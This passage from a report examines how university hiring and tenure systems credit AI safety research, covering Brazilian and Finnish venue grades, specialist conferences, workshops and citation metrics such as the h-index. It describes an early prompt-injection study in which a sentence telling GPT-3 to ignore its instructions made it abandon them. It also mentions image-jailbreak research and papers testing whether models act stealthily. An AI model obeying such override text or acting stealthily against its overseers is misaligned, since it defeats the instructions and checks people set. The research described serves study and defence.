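The first procedure changes little, since two articles in the same journal still get the same classification. *The New Scientific Production Assessment Procedures Implemented by CAPES*, a 2026 account from chemistry, acknowledges that this procedure keeps the concepts of the old system. Chemistry has chosen the second procedure, which can compare an article's citations with the world average for articles of the same field, type and age. Another presentation from UFPR (2025) describes the reform as a goodbye to the journal grades, "but not yet".

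Computing conferences may in effect keep their grades. PGC-UFF (2026), the computing programme of the Fluminense Federal University, bases its requirements for students on CAPES's rules for 2025–2028. It gives a conference paper the better of two classifications, one from the list Qualis Conferências 2025 and one from the conference's h5-index. Neither classification takes account of the paper's own citations or requires anyone to read the paper. The h5-index thresholds are the same as in 2019, but grades B1 to B4 are now called A5 to A8.

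Taking the better classification helps safety researchers, because a conference that is missing from the list but has an h5-index of 15 still gets an A4. An A4 satisfies the programme's requirement for both master's and doctoral students, but the paper must be a full paper in the main research track. The programme excludes position papers, which ICML and NeurIPS accept in separate tracks, so a student who published an argument about AI risk in one of those tracks would need another paper to meet the requirement.

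The second and third procedures could, in principle, help the sample professor more. Paper 7, the workshop paper, would do well on citations, but the comparison with the world average uses Scopus data, and Scopus is unlikely to cover a non-archival paper. The professor would need evaluators who were willing to read the paper and accept it as a publication.

### Finland's levels

The Finnish Publication Forum, or JUFO, sorts journals, conferences and book publishers into levels. Level 1 is the basic level for refereed research, level 2 is for leading venues and level 3 is for the best. Anything that doesn't meet the level 1 criteria is listed under "other identified publication channels", formerly level 0. Panels of researchers decide the levels in each discipline.

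Finland's education ministry gives more weight to publications in higher-level venues when it divides part of the universities' core funding. A conference's level therefore affects the income of universities whose researchers publish there, which gives those researchers a reason to ask for a higher level.

### The case for ICLR

The computing panel met on 19 May 2026 to review the conferences at level 2. Its minutes, JUFO's *Panel meeting (2) 19.5.2026* (2026), record seven proposals to raise ICLR from level 1, five to level 2 and two to level 3.

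Most of them compared ICLR with NeurIPS and ICML, which were both at level 3. One gave ICLR's h5-index as 362, against 371 for NeurIPS and 272 for ICML, and cited its A* rating from CORE, ICORE's predecessor. Others mentioned CSRankings or an acceptance rate of 25–30%. One called ICLR's level "a huge injustice". Another pointed out that the three conferences stagger their deadlines, so a researcher can submit a paper rejected by one to the next within a month. It also argued that machine learning researchers regard AISTATS as a second choice, even though AISTATS was at level 2.

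The proposal to raise AISTATS to level 3 made the opposite argument, that AISTATS is comparable to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Its only evidence was a link to the conference's CORE page.

The panel put ICLR at level 2 and left AISTATS there. These ratings may not settle whether either conference deserves level 3. The panel was preparing a preliminary list for level 2, and it also entered a 2 for FOCS and ACL, two leading conferences already at level 3. Unless it meant to demote both, which would be surprising, it was leaving level 3 for a later decision.

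ICLR had to wait in Finland, as it did in China, because in November 2023 the panel postponed all proposals for levels 2 and 3 until the next general review. These reviews take place every four years. The panel was also limited to 66 conferences at levels 2 and 3 combined, the same number as before.

ICLR's case would be hard to repeat for safety conferences. Proposals for eight conferences cited CSRankings to argue for level 3, which proposals for FAccT, AIES and SaTML cannot do. But the panel doesn't simply follow CSRankings. It kept NAACL, a language-processing conference that CSRankings counts, at level 1.

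### Young and small conferences in Finland

In 2016 the Publication Forum stopped routinely adding conferences under their own names. A conference without its own entry takes the level of the series or publisher that issues its proceedings, and researchers can propose a separate entry if they think the conference deserves a different level. As publishers, ACM and IEEE are both at level 1.

FAccT, AIES and SaTML all started after 2016, and none appears among the proposals for separate entries made since the end of 2022. FAccT therefore probably has level 1 through ACM, and SaTML through IEEE. AIES, which ACM runs with an AI society, probably also has level 1 for any year in which ACM published the proceedings.

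| Paper | Venue | Brazil, 2017–2020 | Finland, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | NeurIPS, ICML | A1 | 3 |
| 3 | ICLR | A1 | 1, rising to 2 |
| 4 | FAccT | None | Probably 1, through ACM |
| 5 | SaTML | None (started in 2023) | Probably 1, through IEEE |
| 6 | AIES | A2 | Probably 1 if ACM published it |

The Finnish system is more generous to a conference that is only a year or two old. It requires no citations, minimum number of papers or recommendation from a learned society, as long as the conference's publisher has a level. In Brazil, the conference may get no grade until its h5-index rises or a committee notices it. After that, it can move up faster in Brazil, because its grade rises with citations and the top grades have no fixed number of places.

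Small conferences can reach level 2 in Finland. The panel raised RECOMB, a computational biology conference that accepted 40 papers in 2022, after a proposal described it as the most important in its area and gave acceptance rates of around 20%. ICER, the computing education conference, accepted 25 papers that year at a rate of 17%. Its supporters asked for level 3 and described its refereeing in detail, but the panel left it at level 1 and put it on a watch list. The panel did not record why the two cases differed. A proposal for SaTML might do better if, like the one for RECOMB, it asked for level 2 and named conferences of similar standing already at that level.

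Workshops can also reach level 1. The panel had already raised one IEEE workshop series from level 0 in 2024. According to a proposal for the change, the workshops gave each paper more than two reviews, rejected over half the submissions and published the rest through IEEE. This precedent would not help papers 7 and 8 in the sample record, because their workshops published no proceedings.

### Grades applied to individuals

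In 2019 CAPES called the Qualis criteria in principle inadequate for assessing individual researchers, and it repeated with the 2017–2020 list that the grades were for programmes. The Publication Forum also advises against using its levels to assess individual researchers.

Brazilian universities have used these grades to choose professors anyway. UFSJ's *Edital Recredenciamento* (2021), a notice about which professors may continue to teach in a graduate computing programme, includes tables of conference grades. A programme whose rating depends partly on the grades of its papers has a reason to choose professors by the same grades.

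The form from UFG converts the grades into points for applicants. A conference paper earns 8 points if the conference is graded A1 to A4, 4 if it has a lower grade, and 1 if it is ungraded. An applicant can get at most 2 points from papers at ungraded conferences. With the 2017–2020 grades, the sample professor's six conference papers would earn 34 points: 8 each for NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AIES, and 1 each for FAccT and SaTML. The form uses the newer grades for 2021–2024, and the total rises to 48 if FAccT and SaTML are both graded A4 or higher in them.

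## Workshops and conferences devoted to safe and trustworthy AI

FAccT, AIES and SaTML send full papers to referees and publish proceedings, as NeurIPS does. A typical safety workshop reviews papers lightly and publishes no proceedings. A committee that counts only listed venues may give no credit for either specialist conferences or workshops, although acceptance at a specialist conference is much better evidence of quality.

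### Four specialist conferences

| Conference | First meeting | Publisher | Recent size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAccT | 2018 | ACM | 325 of 985 submissions accepted in 2026 (33%) |
| AIES | 2018 | AAAI Press | 238 of 748 accepted in 2025 (32%) |
| SaTML | 2023 | IEEE | 1,026 pages of proceedings in 2025 |
| IASEAI | 2025 | AAAI Press | 58 items in the 2026 proceedings |

AAAI Press belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the society behind the general AI conference AAAI.

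FAccT and AIES are a little less selective than NeurIPS, whose main programme accepted 25.8% of papers in 2024 (NeurIPS, *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs*). They are much less selective than the security conference NDSS, which has an acceptance rate of 16.1% (NDSS, 2025). But a high acceptance rate can't be the whole reason CSRankings leaves out FAccT and AIES, since it counts two robotics conferences that accept over 40% of papers.

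FAccT's acceptance rate for 2026 partly reflects a new revision stage. The conference accepted 109 papers outright and invited revisions of another 304, due within three and a half weeks. It eventually accepted 216 of those. The chairs stress that making the requested changes did not guarantee acceptance, because the referees judged each revised paper afresh. Journals work in much the same way, so a committee has little reason to think less of a paper accepted after revision.

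FAccT is a good fit for AI safety in the broad sense. Its listed topics include red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), value alignment and sociotechnical approaches to safety. But it excludes work that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of computing or that concerns "purely hypothetical" problems, so a theorem about how a future system might escape human control would probably be out of scope. Of the 325 papers in 2026, only 32 listed developing and deploying systems as their main focus, compared with 115 that listed evaluation.

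FAccT's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* describes the conference as a computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus. If ICORE left it out because it judged the subject not to be mainly computing, the organisers would presumably disagree.

AIES is more open to safety in the narrow sense. Its latest call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), includes "control, alignment, and scalable oversight" among its topics. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly.

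AIES has also grown quickly. *The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (2025) lists 237 submissions in 2023 and 748 in 2025. The general chairs called the 2025 selection the most competitive so far, but the acceptance rate was lower in 2023, at 29%. Evaluators who think of AIES as a small gathering attached to another conference are relying on an impression that is several years old.

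Its publisher matters in Finland, where a conference without its own entry takes its publisher's level. According to AAAI's *Archives*, AAAI Press published the 2025 proceedings, so a 2025 paper could not get its level from ACM.

SaTML covers attacks on machine learning, defences, privacy, verification and fairness. Its fourth meeting took place in Munich in March 2026 (IEEE SaTML, *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The bound proceedings for the previous year, *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)* (2025), fill two volumes, which would hold about 50 to 70 papers at 15 to 20 pages each.

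The refereeing is demanding for a conference of that size. Under the 2025 rules in IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, two referees read each paper first, and the chairs reject it early if they see no path to acceptance. Researchers can submit a paper that failed at another conference, such as NeurIPS, but they must attach the reviews from the last attempt and explain how they responded.

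The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) runs the newest of the four conferences. Its first meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was by invitation only, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The second drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

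Papers from the second meeting are archival. AAAI Press allows each up to ten pages of content and registers a permanent identifier for it. The proceedings listed by IASEAI include tests of whether leading models can act stealthily, a proposed international agreement against building superintelligence too early, and a model that predicts foot complications in diabetic patients. The papers are dated 15 July 2026, almost five months after the meeting.

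CSRankings's selection of conferences excludes FAccT, AIES and SaTML, but the site could count them without collecting new data because dblp already indexes them. The dblp page *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)* goes back to the first meeting in 2018, and *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)* goes back to 2023. The page for *AIES 2024* has a section headed "Full Archival Papers".

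### COLM and TMLR

COLM and TMLR both accept safety papers, though neither is specifically about safety. COLM first met in 2024 and covers language models in general. It peer-reviews and publishes full papers, so they are archival.

TMLR, a journal that started in 2022, takes submissions all year. It asks referees whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested, but not whether the result is important. The papers it accepted in one October week included a method for removing chosen concepts from image generators, which counts as safety work in the broad sense (TMLR, 2025).

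TMLR's acceptance policy suits replications and careful negative results, which help people learn whether a safety method works. Acceptance is evidence that a paper is sound, but a committee still needs someone to read the paper or check who cites it to learn whether it matters.

### How a non-archival workshop works

Workshop organisers normally have to propose their workshop to a conference each year, and the conference's workshop chairs choose among the proposals. ICLR received 151 proposals for 2026, up from 122 the year before. The chairs accepted 40 of the 135 valid proposals, as many as the available rooms could hold. Alignment was among the topics, but the chairs tried to avoid accepting many workshops on the same topic. A good safety workshop may therefore not return the following year, and an evaluator can't look up its history as easily as a conference's.

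The organisers then invite short papers. The *Call for Papers* for AItoASE, a workshop on AI in science and engineering, is typical. It allows up to eight pages for a long paper and four for a short one, with no archival publication. Reviewing is quick, and the 2026 edition of SafeML, a workshop on trustworthy machine learning, planned to notify authors three weeks after the deadline.

Many workshops accept most of what they receive. One on evaluating language models accepted 188 of 244 submissions (77%) as posters and chose only five for talks. Acceptance as a poster there shows little more than that the paper was competent and on topic. Selection for a talk is considerably better evidence of quality and is worth mentioning in a candidate's file.

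Conferences generally let authors submit work they have already presented at a workshop. For its 2026 conference, AAAI barred papers under review at another archival conference or journal. Its call for papers for a companion conference on applications explicitly exempted preprints and workshops "with a limited audience and without archival proceedings". In 2025, SaTML barred substantial overlap with a workshop paper only if the workshop published proceedings.

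Some workshops publish their papers, so authors have to check each workshop's policy. SafeML puts all its accepted papers in IEEE's digital library. A researcher who publishes early results there gains an archival publication but may be unable to publish the full study at SaTML unless it is substantially different from the workshop paper.

FAccT and AIES also offer a non-archival option because journals in law, philosophy and the social sciences may refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings. FAccT reviews non-archival papers the same way as archival ones but publishes only an abstract. AIES publishes a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, which must stay online for at least two years.

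Some conferences publicly label non-archival papers. EAAMO, a conference on equity and algorithms, puts "(Non-archival)" after the title *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* in its *Accepted Papers*. A hurried evaluator might mistake a paper with this label for a workshop paper. A committee that ignores everything non-archival will exclude fully refereed FAccT and AIES papers along with four-page workshop papers, so candidates who choose the non-archival option should state in their publication list that the paper had a full review.

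### Two papers with different histories

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, began as a preprint in 2024. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. The researchers built images that jailbroke one model and found that the same images mostly did not work on others.

The paper was a contributed talk at SoLaR, a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language models, according to the workshop's *List of accepted papers*. It then appeared as an archival paper in the main programme of ICLR in April 2025. The ICLR deadline had fallen before the workshop took place in December, so the talk did not delay publication.

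A committee that counts venues would have given the workshop talk no credit and counted the ICLR paper as a full A* publication on ICORE's scale. In China, where ICLR had no class yet, the ICLR paper would usually have received no credit either. CSRankings would give any professor among the authors less than a tenth of a point, because the paper has more than a dozen authors.

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), by Perez and Ribeiro, showed that a user could make GPT-3, then a leading language model, abandon its instructions by typing a sentence that told it to ignore them. It was one of the first studies of prompt injection, now a central problem in the security of AI systems. The paper won the best paper award at the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022. Although it remained a workshop paper, later research on prompt injection cites it widely.

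The paper would score zero on CSRankings, ICORE and the Chinese list. The department at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs would count it as a significant publication, because it has far more than the 30 outside citations the department asks for. A committee using one of the venue lists would have to learn of the paper another way, most likely from an outside letter.

Paper 7 in the sample record, the workshop paper with 150 citations, could still follow the same route as the jailbreak paper. If the professor expanded it and NeurIPS accepted it, each of its six authors would earn a sixth of a point on CSRankings, raising the professor's total from 0.575 to 0.742. But the incentive to expand a paper weakens as it succeeds, because people are already reading and citing it. By then, the experiments may also be out of date, and referees may ask what is new. The professor might reasonably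 prefer to spend the time on the next project, and the venue count would then never reflect the workshop paper's influence.

### What is known about career weight

Nobody seems to have surveyed hiring committees about safety workshops, so the firmest evidence comes from written rules, most of which favour conferences. ICORE and the China Computer Federation don't extend a conference's grade to its workshops. The main exceptions among departments are Colorado Springs, with its citation rule, and the Australian computing schools that ask evaluators to recognise good workshop papers in emerging fields. In practice, a committee could be more or less generous to workshop papers than its written rules.

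How institutions report their papers is weaker evidence. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) announced 88 papers at ICML 2026 and immediately divided them into 72 main-track papers and 16 workshop papers. At ICLR that April, it had 33 main-track papers and seven workshop papers (MCML, 2026). Workshop papers made up 18% of the total across both conferences.

The centre includes workshop papers in its headline figure, so it considers them worth announcing. It also lists them separately, which lets readers discount them. A candidate could copy this format, because a mixed list can look like an attempt to pass off workshop papers as NeurIPS papers. The announcements are publicity, though, and don't show how the centre's universities choose professors.

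The difference between the categories can also be small. The centre's main-track papers at ICML include a position paper, which argues a case instead of reporting a new result. It claims that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. The same argument presented at an ICML workshop would have gone in the workshop column.

The specialist conferences' standing is mostly a matter of opinion, and much of the published opinion comes from people who run or attend them. The chairs for 2025 wrote in FAccT (2024) that they wanted the conference to remain "a top-tier publication venue". Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *'Taking Stock at FAccT'*, call it a "relatively new forum" that has become a key space for critical work on AI. Both descriptions may be fair, but a sceptical dean would want the opinion of somebody with no stake in the conference.

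Marius Hobbhahn and David Krueger discuss why safety researchers outside universities avoid conferences, so their statements aren't evidence of what a tenure committee will accept.

### The case for giving workshop papers less credit

Many computer scientists regard workshops as places for early work, and the workshops' rules support this view. SafeML invites short papers on "emerging ideas or preliminary research results". ICLR's guidance for workshop organisers includes support for a Tiny Papers track. It makes little sense to reward researchers as much for a half-finished idea, presented to get comments, as for a finished one.

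Full credit for workshop papers would also have bad effects. Researchers may be able to present the same paper at several workshops, since none of them publishes it, and then publish it at a conference, so a simple count could credit one piece of work three or four times. Researchers would also have a reason to split a study into four-page papers, each with a good chance of acceptance.

These are good reasons to make low credit the default, but much weaker reasons to ignore a paper that has turned out to be important. Perez and Ribeiro's paper had a light review before the workshop, but many other researchers have since tested and extended its attacks, which is a harder test than three referees could have given it. A committee can handle such cases by giving workshop papers no automatic credit and letting candidates submit one or two for reading. The result seems about right for the sample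 professor, since it would help with paper 7 but not with paper 8, a four-page workshop paper with nine citations.

### The choice for an untenured researcher

An assistant professor with a finished safety paper often has to choose between a specialist conference and NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Referees at a specialist conference are more likely to know the subject. FAccT, for instance, assigns papers using the focus areas that authors choose and the referees' own publications. Attendees are also the people most likely to use the work, write letters about it later and become collaborators.

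These venues have an advantage in refereeing, but it is easy to exaggerate. FAccT needed nearly 2,800 reviews in 2026 and had 640 reviewers, fewer than the organizers wanted. Its chairs admit that some reviews lacked detail and that some reviewers and area chairs stopped responding. Rapid growth may cause the same problems at AIES.

Credit for a main conference paper needs no explanation, because a dean in another discipline can find NeurIPS on any list. For a SaTML paper, someone has to explain the venue in a letter or in the department's summary. Researchers can also submit a paper that one main conference rejects to another. If a paper has a 26% chance at each of the three conferences, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%. This is probably optimistic, since a paper that one set of referees rejects is more likely to fail with the next.

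Submitting a paper repeatedly can take most of a year. That delay may not matter much for a proof, but a test of current AI models can be obsolete by the time it is published. Posting the paper on arXiv and presenting it at a non-archival workshop lets other researchers use the work in the meantime, so the delay mainly affects the author's publication list.

The type of paper also affects the choice of venue. Arguments about AI risk were hard to place at NeurIPS in 2025, when its new track for position papers accepted 40 of 496 eligible submissions, about 8%, according to NeurIPS (2025). The organisers deliberately kept the track small, so the figure doesn't show that they disliked the papers. SaTML also takes position papers, and AIES and IASEAI suit arguments about policy. A specialist venue may therefore be the sensible first choice for such papers, even for someone who cares a lot about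 credit.

A paper presenting a new set of safety tests has a better chance at NeurIPS, whose datasets and benchmarks track accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024, almost the same rate as the main programme. Papers on attacks and defences can go to an established security conference. AI and machine learning security was the most common topic among both accepted and rejected papers at NDSS in 2025, so an AI paper there is no longer unusual, though its chances of acceptance are poor.

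Special tracks may reduce the need to choose between a safety venue and a recognised conference. dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* includes a Special Track on AI Alignment in the proceedings of the main AAAI conference, so a paper there has both a safety label and a conference name that CSRankings recognises. Some evaluators may still ask whether a special track is as good as the main track, and ICORE's grades officially cover only the main track. A candidate should find out how the department treats such tracks before relying on one.

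The career risk of choosing a specialist venue also depends on what the researcher has already published. Someone with no paper at a recognised conference takes a serious risk by sending their first good one to SaTML, especially if the mid-term review is a year away. The sample professor already has papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so they can send the next one to the venue with the best readers, unless the department adds up points without a cap.

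## The h-index and the speed of citation

Citations can bring credit to a paper whose venue is on no list, such as paper 7 in the sample record, a workshop paper with 150 citations. But citations take years to build up, and the total depends on which database the evaluator uses.

### Computing the h-index

The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each.

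| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten papers | 150 | 120 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Seven archival papers | 120 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 25 | 12 | 8 | | | |

Across all ten papers, the professor has 499 citations and an h-index of 9, since the ninth most-cited paper has 9 citations and the tenth has 8. With only the archival papers, the total is 310 and the h-index is 7.

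Leaving out three papers cuts the citation total by 38% but the h-index by only two. Paper 7 adds 150 citations to the total, but the h-index counts it only as one of nine papers with at least nine citations. Removing paper 7 alone would lower the h-index from 9 to 8, and so would removing paper 8, which has only nine citations.

Hirsch designed the h-index to measure broad impact and to limit the effect of a few "big hits," which can inflate a citation total, especially for someone who was one of many authors on them. He acknowledged that it undervalues people with a few seminal papers and an otherwise modest record. Perez and Ribeiro's workshop paper on prompt injection, for example, can add at most one to either author's h-index.

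The professor's seven archival papers can't produce an h-index above 7, so more citations to them wouldn't raise the professor's h-index. A safety researcher who publishes only a few large studies will have a low h-index, however influential those studies are.

Hirsch expected a researcher's h-index to grow roughly in proportion to the years since their first paper. He considered a physicist successful if it rose by about one a year and outstanding if it rose by about two. If the sample professor's first paper came out seven years ago, their h-index has risen by 1.3 a year counting all ten papers, or 1.0 counting only the archival ones. Hirsch's benchmarks don't transfer well to machine learning, because typical h-indexes depend on how many papers people in a field write and how many references each paper has. He also warned that researchers outside the mainstream would not reach the highest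 h-indexes found in popular areas.

### Which papers the databases count

Google Scholar has the broadest coverage. Frachtenberg (2023) notes in *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* that it includes preprints, patents and technical reports as well as refereed papers. It should find all ten papers in the sample record if the two workshops put their papers online. Semantic Scholar, a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, also covers arXiv, so it should find at least papers 7 and 9.

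Scopus is stricter about preprints. According to its help page *What are preprints?* (2024), it shows preprints from arXiv and three other servers on authors' profiles but leaves them out of citation counts and the h-index. It also doesn't record citations made by preprints, which lowers the counts of archival papers. If much of the work that builds on the professor's SaTML paper appears only on arXiv, Scopus will miss those citations. If the figures in the sample record came from Google Scholar, the professor could therefore expect at most 310 citations and an h-index of at most 7 in Scopus.

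Even a NeurIPS paper may be hard to find in Scopus. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, set out to study the top AI conferences but could not match NeurIPS in their copy of Scopus, so they used ICML instead. The problem may have been their matching rather than Scopus's coverage. Without the NeurIPS paper, the professor would have six papers, 190 citations and an h-index of 6.

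Web of Science puts some computer science proceedings in a separate index, the Conference Proceedings Citation Index, according to *Divided by discipline?* (2024). A library guide from Lawrence Technological University describes Web of Science as more selective than Scopus in computer science.

The choice of database matters much less for papers in both databases. Frachtenberg followed 2,088 papers from 50 computer systems conferences for five years after their publication in 2017. Google Scholar gave higher counts than Scopus, but for the 1,965 papers in both, the two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.99. Scopus lacked the other 123. But these were all conference papers, and the sample professor loses most from the exclusion of preprints and workshop papers. A committee that takes one candidate's h-index from Google Scholar and another's from Scopus could easily reverse their order.

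### Citation velocity

Citation velocity is the number of citations gained per unit of time, usually in the first years after publication. Semantic Scholar introduced a version for authors, defined as the average rate at which other people have cited their papers in recent years. It also reported citation acceleration, the change in that rate, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

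Consider two invented papers published at the same time:

| Year after publication | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper A, new citations | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Paper A, total | 30 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 68 | 70 |
| Paper B, new citations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Paper B, total | 5 | 15 | 35 | 75 | 120 | 170 |

A committee that compares papers A and B after three years sees 60 citations for A and 35 for B, or about 20 and 12 a year, and concludes that A is more influential. B overtakes A in the fourth year and leads by 170 citations to 70 after the sixth.

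The committee could have predicted this, because B gained 20 citations in the third year and A gained 10. The average velocity doesn't show that difference, since it is just the total divided by three. The latest year's count is a better guide to a paper's future citations, but it is noisy when the numbers are small, and a year earlier it would also have put A ahead.

Waiting until the tenure decision only partly solves the problem, because a paper like B published at the end of a professor's third year will have had only three years of citations when the tenure committee meets in the sixth. A slow start lowers the h-index less than it lowers the total citation count. After two years B has 15 citations, enough to count for anyone with an h-index of 15 or less, which includes most assistant professors with records like the sample one. But papers that take several years to reach even ten citations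 do lower a young researcher's h-index.

In computer systems, steady growth like B's is more common than an early peak. The median paper in Frachtenberg's data had 23 citations after five years and gained them at a nearly constant rate, and few papers peaked within that time. By Frachtenberg's linear fit, the median paper had about 13 citations after three years, a little over half its five-year total. Citations may come sooner in machine learning. Within AI safety, a paper that tests particular models seems likely to be cited like A, and a theoretical paper on misalignment more like B.

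A large share of early citations are self-citations. Among papers first cited within six months, self-citations averaged 56%, compared with 42% for papers first cited in the following six months. After five years, the average for all papers was 24%. The papers cited earliest also tended to have a free copy online sooner, so posting on arXiv may help safety researchers get cited somewhat faster. Anyone who uses citation velocity to judge a candidate should at least exclude self-citations, as Semantic Scholar does.

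### Delayed recognition of novel papers

The best evidence that early citation counts undervalue some kinds of research comes from outside computer science. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted citations over 15 years to 661,643 research articles from 2001 in Web of Science.

The researchers counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no article since 1980 had cited together, and they scored it higher if the two journals had little in common. By this measure, 89% of articles had no novelty. They called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its subject.

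Over 15 years, the odds of being among the 1% most cited articles in their subject were 57% higher for highly novel articles than for comparable articles with no novelty. But when citations were counted for less than three years, highly novel articles were less likely to be in that group. They became more likely to be in it from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles had a clear advantage only after nine years.

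One of the study's examples is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a tissue slicer inside an electron microscope to image brain tissue layer by layer. The paper didn't reach the top 1% in biology until 2012. An assistant professor with a paper like that could have come up for tenure two years before it reached that level.

Publication in a prestigious journal did not remove the delay in citations. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable articles, so a committee that judged articles by venue instead of early citations would have undervalued them too.

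The extra success came from other disciplines. Highly novel articles had 95% higher odds of being among those most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage within their own field. This may matter for safety papers that lawyers or social scientists use. An evaluator who asks only machine learning experts about such a paper could miss much of its influence.

A slow start is still poor evidence that a paper will succeed later. Highly novel articles had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1%, but that still means a chance of less than 2%. They also had 15% higher odds of ending up among the least cited tenth. The study mostly covers journals, measures novelty only through references and doesn't examine AI safety, much of which uses ordinary machine learning methods. The delay it found should make a committee cautious about low counts in the first three years, but it doesn't justify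 assuming that an uncited safety paper is ahead of its time.

### Choosing a field for comparison

Raw citation counts are hard to compare across fields, so some evaluators use field normalisation. They divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year, so a score of 1 means average.

The result depends heavily on the choice of field. Suppose machine learning papers from the year of the professor's SaTML paper average 50 citations, security papers 20 and papers on the ethics of computing 10. With 25 citations, the paper would score 0.5 as a machine learning paper, 1.25 as a security paper and 2.5 as an ethics paper. Real averages vary even more. In Frachtenberg's data, which cover one year and one broad field, the average ranged from about 4 citations per paper at one conference to about 152 at another.

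Databases often classify a paper by where it appeared, and many papers fit more than one category. About 41% of the articles that Wang and colleagues studied had at least two categories. AI safety papers are as hard to classify as the conferences they appear at. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found large differences in h-index even within AI. The computer vision conference CVPR had an h-index of 634, while ICML and NeurIPS had between 300 and 400. An evaluator therefore sets a higher standard for a paper on fooling image classifiers by comparing it with computer vision papers than with machine learning papers in general.

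Comparing safety papers only with other safety papers would avoid some of this, but someone would have to decide which papers belong. A broad definition of AI safety would group misalignment theory with research on privacy and fairness, although these areas have different readers. A narrow definition might include too few papers in any one year for a stable average.

Averages are misleading because a few papers collect far more citations than the rest. Among the papers Frachtenberg studied, the mean after five years was 55 citations, and three quarters of the papers had 53 or fewer. A paper could have more citations than nearly three quarters of its peers and still score below 1 when its count is divided by the mean. Percentiles, such as the top 10% of a field, avoid this problem but still depend on how the field is chosen.

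Comparing citation counts by publication year also causes problems. An ICLR paper from April has had about eight months longer to gather citations than a NeurIPS paper from December of the same year, unless the NeurIPS paper was already on arXiv the previous winter, in which case it might have had longer. Frachtenberg counted months from each paper's own publication date, which corrects for the different conference dates but not for earlier posting on arXiv.

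### What the h-index predicts

A department hiring an assistant professor cares mainly about what the person will do next. *Does the h-index have predictive power?* (Hirsch, 2007) compared the first 12 years of publishing with the next 12 for 50 physicists who had started around 1980. Their h-index after the first 12 years had a correlation of 0.60 with citations to the papers they wrote afterwards. The correlation was 0.53 for total citations and 0.21 for citations per paper.

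A correlation of 0.60 accounts for about a third of the variation, which is useful but leaves plenty of room for mistakes. The physicists had also worked for 12 years, far longer than a candidate for a first job or tenure.

Other studies found much stronger predictions, but Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, showed that these were partly an illusion. An h-index never falls, so a researcher's future value includes the present one. If each year's gain were completely random, the correlation between the h-index t years into a career and d years later would still be:

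correlation = √(t / (t + d))

Even if researchers' past gains in h-index gave no information about their future gains, the h-index five years after a first paper would have a correlation of 0.71 with its value five years later, because the later value includes the earlier one. At 20 years, the correlation with the value five years later would be 0.89. Penner and colleagues confirmed the problem with artificial careers built from random yearly gains. They also tested a published prediction model on 762 real careers in physics, biology and mathematics, and its estimates were least accurate for young researchers. The criticism does not apply to Hirsch's figure of 0.60, which is based only on citations to new papers.

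*The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) compares how 4,000 highly cited researchers, 1,000 of them in computer science, rank by h-index and by scientific awards such as the Turing Award. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. In physics, where some papers have thousands of authors, it fell to zero in one of the study's two databases.

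They attribute the decline to longer author lists. When they divided each paper's citations by its number of authors before computing the index, the correlation was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. The ordinary h-index's correlation still declined when they removed people who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, so giant physics collaborations were not the only cause. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) argues that impact assessments that ignore the number of authors are no longer valid.

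Under this fractional version, the sample professor has an h-index of 6 with all ten papers and 5 with only the archival ones. The arXiv report falls from 30 citations to 3 because its citations are divided among ten authors. Large safety projects lose the most credit, as they do under CSRankings' adjusted count.

Awards are an imperfect standard because they often come decades after the research and prize committees may look at citations themselves. The study is good evidence against ranking senior scientists by h-index, but because its subjects were already famous, it doesn't show how well the index works at a tenure review.

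### Longer reference lists and citations written by AI

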